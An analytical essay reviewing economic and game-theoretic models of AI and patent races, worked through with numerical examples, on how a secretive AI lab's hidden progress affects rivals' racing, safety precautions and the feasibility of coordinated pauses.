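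Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects with historical cases. Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower gave the speed of the American satellite program low priority. After the launch he made speed a priority again, and the first American satellite was in orbit four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and, by their account, set off no race with its rivals. Both cases fit the prediction that hiding a small gap keeps rivals from racing, but they were picked as illustrations, and the satellite case shows a change in speed without providing evidence about safety.

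How decisive the AI race is depends on the type of research. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate low decisiveness with early, uncertain research and high decisiveness with final stages and well-established fields. Companies that improve a known method with more chips are probably in a more decisive race. A lab that depends entirely on an untested idea is in a less decisive one, and the model then supports letting rivals see its progress. If the idea works and only building the system remains, the recommendation may reverse. In a plain-language summary of the work, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying heavily on any single model, including their own.

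They also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If both states' precautions count equally, each bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. In the unknown case with no luck, safety drops from 80% to 44%. The change matters for a lab that ships nothing because such a lab can have an accident with an internal system even if it never wins.

### Laggards who gamble

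In Armstrong's model a large known gap is always good for safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, found that the effect of a large gap depends on how bad losing is for the laggard and whether it has a realistic chance of winning. In its model two states can see each other's technical knowledge, which rises by chance from level 1 to level 3. In each period a state can deploy what it has or wait until it understands the technology better. At level 3 the technology is safe. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing lowers a state's payoff by *e*, which is less than 1.

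In a simplified version, a laggard that waits is certain to lose, while one that deploys now has a 10% chance of disaster, a 20% chance of victory and a 70% chance of defeat. If disaster counts as a loss of 1 and defeat as a loss of *e*, the laggard's expected loss is *e* if it waits and 0.1 + 0.7*e* if it deploys. Deploying is therefore better for the laggard whenever *e* is above one third. If the chance of victory is only 5%, *e* must be above two thirds. If there is no chance of victory, deploying is never better.

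A laggard that catches up may become more careful, because it can get the same performance with a version it understands better. When enmity is high, a gap with a capable laggard is therefore more dangerous than a tie. Stafford and colleagues compare this laggard to a runner too far back to win fairly but close enough to win by cutting a corner. When enmity is moderate, or the laggard is hopelessly behind, the laggard waits, and a tie is more dangerous than a gap.

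Learning that a secretive lab is ahead could therefore slow a rival down or speed it up. A company with a weak AI model might give up. A company with a strong one might release it before finishing its tests, which it wouldn't have been tempted to do if the lab's lead had stayed secret. The theoretical model leaves out effort, so it can't be used to tell whether the company would also work harder.

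### One more competitor

A secretive lab also adds a firm to the market, however much its rivals know about it. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of intellectual tasks. In their model, when a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

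When there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained in a UChicago Harris account (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. More money per firm always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on risk reverses at the critical number. When there are few firms, extra money can make development safer.

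The result on fragmentation applies directly only if SSI's investors would otherwise have backed existing labs, in which case their money has mainly split the same AI funding among more labs. If they wouldn't have funded AI at all, their money has also increased the total.

A firm that credibly commits to going slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too, according to UChicago Harris. A lab that nobody can inspect would find it hard to make such a commitment credible, however careful it was.

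*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into three parts: impatience for results, harm that falls on others, and the contest to be first. Rivals' beliefs about a hidden lab would mainly affect the contest to be first.

### Methods, goals and safety work

Bostrom's argument about openness concerns how far ahead the leading developer is more than what rivals know about its lead. Suppose a control system needs six months of work after the rest of an AI is finished. A developer with a year's lead can pause to do that work, but if one with a three-month lead did so, a less careful developer would overtake it. Sharing code and algorithms shrinks leads, so in Bostrom's view it can remove the option of pausing. It also makes it harder to use any safety measure that slows the AI down.

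In Armstrong's terms, publishing methods reduces the gap Δ, while publishing capabilities reveals it. Keeping methods secret can therefore preserve a gap that lets a leader be careful, even if keeping capabilities secret does harm. This holds most clearly when the secretive lab is ahead. If it is behind but has one good idea the leader lacks, publishing that idea might widen the leader's lead.

Bostrom thinks openness about goals might build trust and ease competitive pressure, as cross-holdings of stock might. In these models, that corresponds to lower enmity. In Armstrong's model, with a public gap of 0.3, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety from 30% to 60%. A lab that kept its goals as private as its research would give up that benefit.

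Bostrom partly disagrees with Stafford and colleagues about sharing safety techniques. Bostrom considers it unambiguously good if it doesn't reveal too much else. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with an enmity of 0.3, the leader and the laggard both hold back their most powerful technology if deploying it carries a disaster risk above about 20%, and both deploy it if the risk is below about 17%. A safety improvement that cuts the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make the race more dangerous, while one that cuts it close to zero would help. A secretive lab that refuses to share half-finished safety work might then do some good unintentionally, though hiding a finished solution would be much harder to defend.

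### One hidden lab among visible ones

None of these models describes the situation a secretive lab creates. In the models by Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al., either every lab's capabilities are hidden or none are, and in the model by Stafford et al., everyone's knowledge is visible. SSI can use its competitors' products and read what they publish, so it knows nearly as much about them as it would if their capabilities were public, while they have to guess at SSI's.

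In a simple example of how a visible company might respond, the company has a capability of 1 and an enmity of 1, so it cares only about winning safely. It treats the hidden lab's score as a random number and ignores that the lab may be adjusting to it.

| What the company believes about the lab's score | Safety it chooses |
|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | 50% |
| Anywhere from 0.5 to 1 | 25% |
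| Certainly above 1 | No reason to cut safety, since it can't win |

In the first row the company's chance of winning is 1 − *s*, so it maximizes *s*(1 − *s*) and chooses one half. If the first belief is correct, a company that overestimates the lab as in the second row takes half the precautions it should. A company that overestimates the lab even more has no reason to take any extra risk. A full model would also have to include how the lab responds to its view of the company, and a lab that saw its rivals far behind could be very careful and still expect to win.

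The published models can't produce such overestimation, because every player starts with the correct range of capabilities. They also treat the information case as fixed, although a real lab chooses how secretive to be, and its rivals can try to find out what it is hiding. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave voluntary disclosure, spying and the decision whether to enter the race to future work. If a secretive lab's reputation persuades some companies to stay out of the race and others to join, the change in the number of competitors could affect the danger more than any change in labs' safety levels.

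## Models of research races with hidden progress

Economists who study patent races ask how hard competitors work and when they give up. In most of their models, the worst outcome for a firm is losing its money, and no disaster can hit everyone. Racing here therefore means speed and spending, and the models are of little use for studying safety.

### When everyone can see who is ahead

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, start with two firms that pay a fixed amount per year to look for a discovery. The longer a firm has worked, the better its chance of success on any given day. One firm alone would make a profit, but both would expect a loss if both kept going until the end. In this case, the firm that starts even slightly later doesn't compete at all.

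The reason is that the leader will be the first to gain enough experience to make staying in the race worthwhile whatever its rival does. The follower would then have to quit, and since both firms can foresee this, the follower quits at the start, even though luck might have given it the discovery.

A follower competes only if it has some chance of becoming the favorite. It has a chance if the research comes in stages, because it may get lucky and finish a stage first. It also has a chance if firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay, because it can catch up before the leader responds. As that delay shrinks to nothing, even a tiny head start becomes decisive again.

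Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), they added luck and found that the leader works harder than the follower, and that effort rises as the gap narrows and is greatest when the firms are level.

This does not always hold. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, objected that many models ignored what firms had learned from earlier work. When he included this knowledge in his model, the firm that was behind sometimes worked to catch up. Experimental results are also mixed. Kassab and Xie (2025) found that tied players put in the most effort and followers the least, but a patent-race experiment also called *Racing with uncertainty* gave the 1987 model only limited support.

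If rivals can't see each other's progress, the size of the gap can't discourage the one behind or let the one ahead relax. *Chasing Contests* (Chen and Liu, 2024) models a race with a fixed deadline in which the leader already has one of the two breakthroughs it needs and the chaser has neither. The leader tends to procrastinate. If it would learn of the chaser's first breakthrough, it can safely idle until then. If it wouldn't, it starts work earlier than it would if it knew the chaser had nothing, but later than if it knew the chaser had caught up.

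The chaser keeps working at least as long when its progress is hidden as when it is visible, because hidden success doesn't prompt the leader to start working. The overall effect on the leader is ambiguous. In Chen and Liu's numerical examples, the leader starts working sooner when progress is visible, unless the deadline is short. Their business example of a procrastinating leader is Nokia before the smartphone, which is not much like today's leading AI companies.

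### A two-stage race in numbers

Suppose a company and a secretive lab each have to find a new training method and then build a system with it. Each stage takes a year on average, with the same chance of success every week. The company spends $4 billion a year while it works, and the lab never gives up. The first to finish both stages gets $10 billion and the other gets nothing.

If both have finished the first stage, each has an even chance of winning and the race lasts another six months on average. The company's position is then worth 5 − 2 = $3 billion. If only the company has finished the first stage, it wins three times out of four and expects nine more months of work, so its position is worth 7.5 − 3 = $4.5 billion.

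Finishing the first stage costs a company $4 billion on average. Finishing is worth $4.5 billion while the lab is still in its own first stage, but only $3 billion once the lab has moved on. A company that can see the lab's progress therefore quits as soon as the lab finishes its first stage.

A company that can't see the lab's progress has to estimate it. If nobody has won after *t* years, the chance *p* that the lab has finished its first stage is *t*/(1 + *t*), or one third after six months and one half after a year. Finishing its own first stage is then worth 4.5 − 1.5*p* billion dollars to the company. This falls to $4 billion when *p* reaches one third, so the company gives up after six months without success.

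Suppose the lab finishes its first stage after three months. The company that can see the lab's progress stops at once, while the other works for up to three more months. If the lab is still stuck after a year, the company that can see this is still working, while the other had given up six months earlier.

| Prize | When a company still in the first stage quits, if it can see | If it can't see | Average total work if it can see | If it can't see |
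|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | When the lab finishes its first stage | After 6 months | 10.5 months | 7.8 months |
| $11 billion | When the lab finishes its first stage | After 30 months | 10.5 months | 14.7 months |

With a $10 billion prize, secrecy cuts the company's work by a quarter. With an $11 billion prize, secrecy increases that work by 40%, because the company keeps going until it suspects much more strongly that it is behind. Above $12 billion, the company would continue even if it knew it was one stage behind, so secrecy makes no difference. Predicting the effect of secrecy in this race would require knowing the prize to within about 10%, and nobody knows the value of winning an AI race that precisely.

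The formula for the company's suspicion is a special case of one that Kim and Poggi derived. In their model, a rival becomes more likely to have made its breakthrough as time passes. But a rival with the breakthrough would probably finish soon afterwards, so a race that is still going is evidence that the rival doesn't have it yet. If the breakthrough takes four years on average and the remaining work takes two, a firm's estimate of the probability that its rival has the breakthrough never goes above one half. This reasoning assumes that outsiders would notice if the rival finished, so it fails for a lab that might complete a system and tell nobody.

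Kim and Poggi also compared visible and hidden progress. In their model, each firm can develop a product with an old technology or first look for a faster one. For a middle range of research speeds, a firm that sees its rival find the new technology switches to the old one because it no longer has time to search. A firm that can't see its rival's progress keeps searching, or eventually splits its resources between searching and developing the product with the old technology. Secrecy therefore delays the product by misdirecting effort, even though each firm still in the race spends the same amount per year.

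### When nobody knows whether it can be done

All this assumes that the task is possible. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, pointed out that when a rival gets halfway, a firm learns both that it is behind and that the task may be easier than it feared.

In the two-stage race, this effect can be large enough to decide whether the company competes at all. With the prize raised to $14 billion, finishing the first stage is worth $7.5 billion to the company if the lab hasn't finished it and $5 billion if it has. If the company thinks there is only a 50% chance that the new training method exists, the expected value of trying is half of $7.5 billion, or $3.75 billion. That is less than the $4 billion cost, so the company stays out. If it sees the lab succeed, it knows that the method exists and that trying is worth a certain $5 billion, so it joins the race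 even though it is behind, whereas it would have stayed out if the lab had hidden its success.

A rumor that the lab has succeeded can be enough to make the company start work. If the company thinks there is a 20% chance that the lab has already succeeded, and otherwise still sees a 50% chance that the method exists, trying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 3.75 = $4 billion, which equals its cost. If the company thinks the lab's chance of having succeeded is any higher, it starts work. A similar rumor would have had the opposite effect in the $10 billion race, where nobody doubted that the method existed. In that race, a company that saw more than a one-third chance that the lab had finished its first stage would never have started. Overestimating a secretive lab's progress can therefore speed up a rival that doubts the approach and stop one that is sure of it.

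Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, found that firms unsure whether an innovation is possible become more pessimistic as time passes without success, so they cut their research spending and may leave the race. Firms that can't see their rivals' failures have less reason to become pessimistic.

*Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* combines these effects. In its model, a firm that announces a first-stage success collects a reward but lets its rival start on the second stage. Early in the race, the rival might soon succeed anyway, so the firm announces and takes the reward. Later, an unsuccessful rival is close to giving up, and an announcement would keep it in the race, so the firm stays silent.

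In a numerical example, the first stage has an 80% chance of being possible, and if it is, a firm takes a year on average to complete it. The rewards total 1.2 and research costs 0.8 per year. Firms announce any success in the first five weeks and hide any later one. Those that still have nothing after 15 weeks quit. If neither firm succeeds, the two work about 31 weeks in total, compared with 36 if they could have seen each other's successes.

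If research costs only 0.2 per year, the result reverses, and the firms together do slightly more research when they can't see each other's progress (3.07 years) than when they can (3.00). A firm that can't see its rival's progress fears that the rival has already solved the first stage, which would halve its own reward, so it quits sooner. But it also can't be sure that the rival has failed, so it stays hopeful for longer that the stage can be solved. The fear matters more when costs are high, because firms then quit while they still think the stage is probably solvable. When costs are low, the hope matters more, because firms keep going until they doubt that the stage can be solved at all.

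### Reading a rival that stays

Even a silent competitor reveals whether it is still in the race. *Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010) models two firms that each have a private estimate of how promising a project is. Neither firm can see the other's estimate, only whether the other has quit. Both grow more pessimistic as time passes without success, but each is partly reassured that the other is still in the race, since a firm with a very poor estimate would have quit by now.

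When one firm quits, the other can work out how pessimistic its rival's estimate was. The remaining firm may then quit immediately and wish it had left earlier, which Moscarini and Squintani call the survivor's curse. This can lead two firms with quite different costs to abandon a project at almost the same time, which they wouldn't do if they had shared their estimates.

Hiding the estimates can lengthen or shorten the research. In an example that Moscarini and Squintani solve in full, the two firms' combined time on a failed project is longer than with shared estimates if the survivor's curse occurs, the same if the less efficient firm leaves clearly first, and shorter if the more efficient firm leaves clearly first.

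They give fifth-generation computers as an example of a line of research that several teams took up and then dropped. Japanese, American, British and European programs pursued these massively parallel machines in the 1980s and gave up on them in the early 1990s. This is weak evidence for the curse, because the machines' commercial failure was public and each program could have drawn its own conclusion.

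A secretive lab's fundraising and hiring show rivals that it is still in the race, which may encourage them even while people inside the lab are losing faith. In the model, some firms enter the race only if they see the other firm enter.

### The fear of being beaten

In the models so far, firms choose whether to keep working. Real firms also have to decide when to stop improving an invention and file for a patent or, in AI, when to stop improving a model and release it. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models two firms whose inventions gain value in random steps. The pace of research is fixed, and each firm chooses only when to file. The first to file has an advantage.

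If two firms can't see each other's progress, each files for a patent once its invention reaches a threshold value, and that threshold falls over time. After a month, the rival has probably achieved little, so a firm can wait for something better. After three years of silence, the rival may be one step away from filing, so the firm will settle for less.

Hopenhayn and Squintani found that the race is shorter when firms can see each other's progress. Each firm wants to file just before the other, so both plan to file earlier and earlier, and the value an invention must reach before they file drops at once instead of gradually. When progress is hidden, a firm doesn't know that its rival is close to filing, and it goes on improving its invention. Suppose the threshold for filing under hidden progress starts at 10 and sinks toward 4. Firms that could see each other would file, at the latest,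 when their two inventions were together worth more than 8.

A company competing with a secretive lab would then release a better model, but later, than if it could watch the lab catching up. Each year the lab stayed silent, the company would become more willing to release a mediocre model. Hopenhayn and Squintani add that when results are more likely to leak, firms may hurry to patent minor inventions. Their result assumes that both firms' progress is hidden, but here only the lab's is, because the company sells its models.

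A firm may not know whether it has a rival. In Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2012), *Potential competition in preemption games*, competitors appear at random, secret times, and each learns of the other only when the other moves. In this model, competition doesn't simply intensify over time, and secrecy tends to reduce the waste from rushing to be first.

Secrecy can have the opposite effect when firms hide their commitment to a project as well as their research. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai, 2022) models two firms that can investigate a project before making an irreversible commitment, such as starting mass production of a self-driving car. Neither sees what the other has found or whether it has committed. Each has to weigh the risk that its rival commits first against the risk of committing to a bad project.

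Suppose a company thinks there is a 60% chance that its approach works. Committing now and being first would gain it $10 billion if the approach works and lose it $10 billion if it doesn't, an average gain of $2 billion. A free test would show whether the approach works. With no rival, waiting for the test would be worth 0.6 × 10 = $6 billion. But if the company expects its rival to commit during the test, and coming second is worth only $3 billion, waiting is worth 0.6 × 3 = $1.8 billion, so the company commits without testing. If coming second were worth $5 billion, waiting would be worth $3 billion and the company would test.

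Bai found that optimistic firms may decide immediately without investigating, even when investigation is free, because the delay would reduce their payoff. When firms are pessimistic enough, one may drop out and leave the other to investigate. Bai contrasts this with a 2021 model by Bobtcheff and colleagues in which commitments are visible but exits may not be. In that model, a firm worries that its quiet rival has found a flaw and left, so it investigates longer before committing.

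The equivalent for an AI company might be a contract for a huge data center. If a secretive lab could sign one secretly, its rivals would have more reason to sign their own before knowing whether their methods worked. If such contracts always became public, secrecy about research alone would put less pressure on rivals.

### What decides the direction

When it is unclear whether a task is possible, hiding a success slows down rivals who would have taken it as proof that the task can be done, while hiding a failure keeps rivals working on something they would otherwise have abandoned. If the task is clearly possible, hiding a success can instead keep a trailing rival from quitting the race.

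A prize for second place weakens most of these effects. If second place in the $10 billion race paid more than $6 billion, the company would keep working on its first stage whether or not it knew the lab had finished its own. Secrecy would then change nothing until somebody won. Companies that expect to share a large market should therefore react less to a hidden lab than companies that expect the winner to take everything.

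The distance between competitors also matters. Suppose research costs $4 billion a year and a company knows that its rival is in its last stage. If the company is in the first of two stages, it needs a prize above $12 billion to continue. If it is in the first of three, it needs more than $28 billion. With a $20 billion prize, the company would therefore quit if it saw that it was two stages behind, but not if it saw that it was one behind. If it can't see its rival's progress, it keeps working for a while even when it is two stages behind, and may eventually quit when it is only one behind because it has come to suspect that the gap is larger.

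## Models of labs that would slow down if they could see their rivals do so

In most patent-race models, a competitor has no reason to want everyone to slow down, but it does if the research could cause a disaster that ruins them all. In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favor a pause if every competitor joined in. A secretive lab makes such a pause harder because it hides its restraint along with its progress. Its rivals may have a fair idea of its capabilities and still work at full speed because they can't tell whether it has stopped.

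Fudenberg and Koh model firms that would slow down if they could see their rivals do so in two papers, *Racing to Ruin* and *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In both, racing means developing at full speed. Firms don't choose how much to spend, and they can reduce the danger only by slowing down or stopping.

### How far two visible firms go

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance their technology at the same fixed speed. Each firm chooses when to stop and can't start again. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, which is the probability of disaster per unit of time, depends on the more advanced of the two technologies. Once both firms have stopped, there is no further risk of disaster, and each keeps earning from the technology it has built.

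If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the technology goes at least as far as a monopolist would take it. It goes no further than the point where a firm level with its rival would gain no more from another step, in percentage terms, than it risks losing in a disaster. This limit assumes the firm expects its rival's technology to stay where it is, which is the most optimistic assumption it could make because any further progress by the rival would cut the firm's profit.

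Neither firm goes past the limit, because either can end the danger alone by stopping there. If one stops, the other prefers to stop too, because its rival is no longer advancing. Both firms can work this out in advance.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm that is one step ahead gets 73% of the market, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. For a firm level with its rival, another step raises profit at a rate of 0.8. The hazard reaches that same rate after ln(4)/0.4 = 3.5 steps, which is the upper limit. The lower limit is 1.9 steps, so competition adds at most 1.6 steps. If the firms split the market equally regardless of which was ahead, both limits would be 1.0.

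Firms stop together only at the upper limit. If they stop before it, they stop one after the other, because the remaining firm gains by going a little further.

### When news of a stop travels slowly

The upper limit depends on firms seeing each other stop. Fudenberg and Koh next assume that a firm learns its rival has stopped only after a random detection lag, averaging 1/ω. During the lag, the firm that stopped loses ground to its rival and is still exposed to the danger.

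To see how long a lag firms can tolerate, take their example with a constant hazard λ of 1, a discount rate *r* of 0.1, and profits that grow at a rate α of 0.5 with a firm's own progress and shrink at a rate β of 0.25 with its rival's. Measured in multiples of current annual profit, if a time unit is a year, a firm's prospects are worth

- 1/*r* = 10 if both firms stop now,
- 1/(*r* + λ − α + β) = 1.18 if both race until disaster strikes,
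- 1/(*r* + λ + β) = 0.74 if it stops and its rival never finds out.

If the rival does find out and then stops as well, stopping first is worth something between 0.74 and 10, depending on the lag:

0.74 + 9.26 × ω/(ω + 1.35).

This equals 1.18, the value of racing, when ω is 1/15. If news takes more than 15 years on average, stopping first is worth less than racing, so racing forever, which makes disaster certain, is an equilibrium. There are also equilibria in which both firms stop, but nothing ensures that the firms reach one. If news takes less than 15 years on average, both firms stop in every equilibrium.

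Fifteen years is a very long lag in a race where disaster arrives after one year on average. A firm would stop even if its rival had only a small chance of hearing in time, because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as a race. The example also uses a lower discount rate than the paper's assumptions allow, since they require *r* to exceed α − β, which is 0.25. With a rate of 0.3, the threshold would be 5 years. That is still long, so in this model, delayed news alone would keep two sensible firms racing to disaster only if the delay were many times longer than the average time to disaster.

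The problem is milder when news travels fast. Each firm wants its rival to stop first so that it can advance a little further before stopping too. Suppose the average detection lag is 0.01 years. A firm then gains only about 0.07 by outlasting its rival, and each firm loses about 7.5 per year while both hold out, so it isn't worth holding out for much longer than the average lag. Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that, when news is fast enough, the expected overshoot beyond the upper limit shrinks in proportion to the lag.

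### A rival that may never stop

The results change when a firm suspects that its rival would never stop, no matter what it learned. Trust here means the probability a firm assigns to its rival being willing to stop.

Firms can coordinate in two ways. One firm can stop first and hope that its rival notices and follows, or both can stop on the same date without waiting for proof. With a shared date, a firm may be tempted to keep going until it hears that the other has stopped.

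Suppose news takes a year to arrive on average, the discount rate is 0.1, and the other numbers are as before. Stopping first is worth 4.68 if the rival is willing to follow and 0.74 if it isn't, while racing is worth 1.18. Stopping first is therefore better than racing if trust is at least 11%. In a joint stop, a firm can stop at once or wait for proof that its rival has stopped. If the rival has stopped, waiting is worth 6.88 and stopping at once is worth 10. If the rival never will, waiting is worth 1.18 and stopping at once is worth 0.74. Waiting is better unless trust is at least 12%.

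When news takes longer than about 1.1 years on average, a joint stop requires less trust than stopping first. If trust is too low for a joint stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster because no firm dares to stop. If trust is high enough for a joint stop but not for stopping first, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria. If trust is high enough for stopping first, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. Two willing firms may still both fail to stop, but the probability is at most (ℓ̄/ℓ)², where ℓ is the odds that a rival is willing and ℓ̄ is the odds needed to stop first. If ℓ is twice ℓ̄, that probability is at most 25%. With faster news, as in the one-year example, the middle case disappears, and both firms race forever unless trust is high enough for stopping first.

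Faster news makes it easier to go first but harder to stop together.

| Average detection lag | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to go first | What happens if trust is 8.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 years | 7.3% | 26% | The firms may stop at once or race forever |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% | They race forever |
| 0.4 years | 21% | 7.2% | One firm is willing to go first |

With a lag of 3.3 years, a firm that waits for proof that its rival has stopped faces years of danger when the rival may already have done so. A firm with 8.3% trust would therefore rather stop on the agreed date. With a lag of one year, the wait is short enough to be tempting, so both firms keep waiting for proof that never comes because neither stops. A firm trusts its rival enough to go first only when the lag falls below about 0.56 years.

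Better monitoring can therefore do harm before it does good. The thresholds are low because the example assumes that racing is almost suicidal, so they are a poor guide to how much trust real companies would need.

### Keeping pace with safety research

Firms have good reason to hesitate before stopping development if they can't resume it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, instead models firms that can slow down and speed up again whenever they like. In the model, there is no danger while the leader stays within what safety research can handle. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up while the leader either waits or paces, which means holding its development to *g*, the fixed speed at which safety research advances.

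Let α again be the rate at which profit rises with a firm's own progress and β the rate at which it falls with its rival's. Suppose that the hazard is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety research. For two firms that start level and exactly at the safe limit, pacing forever is worth

1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)),

and racing forever is worth

1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ).

With the purely illustrative values α = 0.5, β = 0.3, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.3, pacing is worth 1/0.2 = 5 and racing is worth 1/(0.1 + λ). Racing is better for both firms if the hazard λ is below 0.10, and pacing is better if it is above.

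Firms that can see each other's capabilities may still race, because pacing and racing are both equilibria when the hazard is between 0.10 and 0.25. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival races throughout gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing immediately. The leader would lose only 1.5% by slowing down, but it races because it expects no restraint in return. Racing stops being an equilibrium only above a hazard of 0.25, where a leader gains from a brief slowdown even if its rival never slows.

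Higher risk therefore favors pacing in this model, as do faster safety research and more patient firms. Tan reaches the opposite conclusion about risk in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In Tan's model a catastrophe harms both competitors, so the harm cancels out when each compares deploying now with waiting. Greater harm widens the range of cases in which they deploy even though they expect to lose by deploying. The results differ because Tan's firms are trying to deploy first, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's can keep adjusting to each other's speed.

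### How long a deployment lag pacing can survive

The second paper models hidden work with a deployment lag, *L*. Until a firm deploys a new capability, the capability is invisible to its rival and affects neither profits nor risk. A firm could therefore agree to slow down but secretly keep racing, and its rival would find out only after *L* had passed.

Proposition 4 of the paper says when pacing survives this temptation. With a constant hazard, there are three cases:

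- If λ < (1 − *g*)(α − β), pacing is never an equilibrium.
- If λ is at least that high but below (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium only when *L* is no longer than a certain maximum, *L*\*.
- If λ ≥ (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium however long the lag.

In the middle case, a threat sustains the agreement. Each firm paces until it sees the other depart from the agreed path, and then races forever. The threat works less well when the lag is long, because by the time its rival notices, a firm that cheats has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* that the rival can never close.

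To find *L*\*, count time from the moment the cheat's first extra progress reaches the market. For *L* units, the rival's deployed technology still follows the agreed path. After that, the rival's response arrives and cuts further into the cheat's profit. The value of cheating is

*B*(*L*) = (1 − e^(−*aL*))/*a* + e^(−*aL*)/*b*,

where *a* = *r* − α + β*g* + λ and *b* = *r* − α + β + λ.

With the illustrative numbers, *a* is λ − 0.05 and *b* is λ + 0.10. If the hazard is 0.15, then *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.25, so

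*B*(*L*) = 10 − 6e^(−0.1*L*).

Pacing is worth 5. The two options have equal value when e^(−0.1*L*) = 5/6, which gives *L*\* = 10 × ln(6/5) = 1.82. The same calculation gives *L*\* for the other hazards.

| Hazard | Value of cheating | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 14.29 − 9.74e^(−0.07*L*) | 0.7 |
| 0.15 | 10 − 6e^(−0.1*L*) | 1.8 |
| 0.20 | 6.67 − 3.33e^(−0.15*L*) | 4.6 |

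If the time unit is a year, firms could keep their work hidden for about 8 months, 22 months or four and a half years, depending on the hazard, without destroying the agreement. At the middle hazard, a firm that cheats and stays hidden for the full 22 months gains a permanent lead of 0.9 units and earns 31% more profit than it would in a tied race.

The maximum lag is sensitive to the assumptions. Raising the hazard from 0.12 to 0.20 makes it almost seven times as long. At a hazard of 0.15, raising the speed of safety research from 0.5 to 0.6 lengthens it from 1.8 to 4.2, because a firm that paces then gives up less growth. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for AI, so the calculation can't show how much secrecy would still let real companies slow down. A short lag also doesn't guarantee restraint, since racing remains an equilibrium at every lag in this version of the model.

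### A lab with nothing on sale

Neither paper is about a secretive lab competing with visible companies. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that each side is equally slow to learn what the other is doing. A secretive lab would probably learn fairly soon that a major company had stopped developing, because the company's releases would stop too. The company would find it much harder to tell that the lab had stopped, because the lab wasn't releasing anything anyway. Lawfare reports that Anthropic's conditions for a pause include a requirement that each lab verify that the others "have actually stopped", which is hardest to do with a secretive lab.

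We can adapt the first model's formulas to this case by giving each firm its own lag. Suppose the lab would hear that the company had stopped after 0.4 years on average, while the company would take 10 years to hear that the lab had. With the same payoffs as before, the company needs only 7% trust to stop first, and the lab needs 68%. If the company took more than 15 years to hear, the lab would not stop first however much it trusted the company. The visible company would then have to stop first, and it would do so only if it thought the lab might follow.

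Rivals have reason to doubt that a lab would stop if it has promised to sell nothing until it has built one final product. Firms in the model stop because they can still earn money from the technology they already have. A lab without products has no such income, so it would earn nothing if it stopped for good. If it cared only about profit, and a disaster only reduced that profit to zero, it would carry on at any level of risk. A rational lab of this kind would therefore behave exactly like the type that never stops.

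But a lab pledged to one product may also care about the disaster itself. If it considers a disaster ten times as bad as its final product is good, and disaster and success are the only possible outcomes, it should stop once the chance of disaster exceeds 1 in 11. Investors who own other companies would also lose from a disaster, and might press the lab to stop. It could sell its technology to another firm instead of finishing the product alone. A temporary pause would also hurt it less than it would hurt a company with products, since it has no customers to lose. The lab is therefore closer to the type that never stops when deciding whether to quit for good than when deciding whether to wait for safety research. Secrecy makes it harder for rivals to find out which of these considerations matter most to the lab.

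Rivals' beliefs about a secretive lab can change how fast they work. In the example from *Racing to Ruin*, the company would stop immediately if it had no competitor, because the hazard exceeds its gain from further progress. If it expects a competing lab never to stop, it races, because it expects the disaster to happen anyway and can earn more in the meantime. This reasoning holds only if the lab is roughly level with the company. If the lab is far behind, the company can still reduce the danger by stopping, at least until the lab catches up. A company that overestimates the lab's progress may therefore conclude too soon that stopping is pointless.

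The second model needs more adjustment because it assumes that both firms have the same deployment lag. If the lags differ, a firm that breaks the agreement benefits from its rival's lag, not its own. It earns nothing extra until it deploys, and its rival finds out at the same moment, so its advantage lasts for the time the rival needs to bring a response to market. If the hazard is 0.15 and the lag is half a year for the visible company and three years for the lab, the company gains by breaking the agreement because the lab responds too slowly, but the lab doesn't gain by breaking it.

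That result depends on the lab releasing its progress gradually, with each improvement coming out three years after it's built. A lab with one final product would release everything at once. If it had raced in secret for five years while everyone else kept to the agreed pace, it would enter the market with a lead of 2.5 units, and the company's profit would be 53% lower than if the lab had kept to that pace too. The company couldn't respond in time, so fear of such a release could lead it to start racing long before it happened.

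*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also assumes that an AI model endangers no one while a lab keeps it to itself, whereas *Racing to Ruin* assumes that developing it is dangerous. The second assumption seems more accurate for AI systems that could cause harm from inside a lab, a risk that the research organization METR has begun to assess at AI companies.

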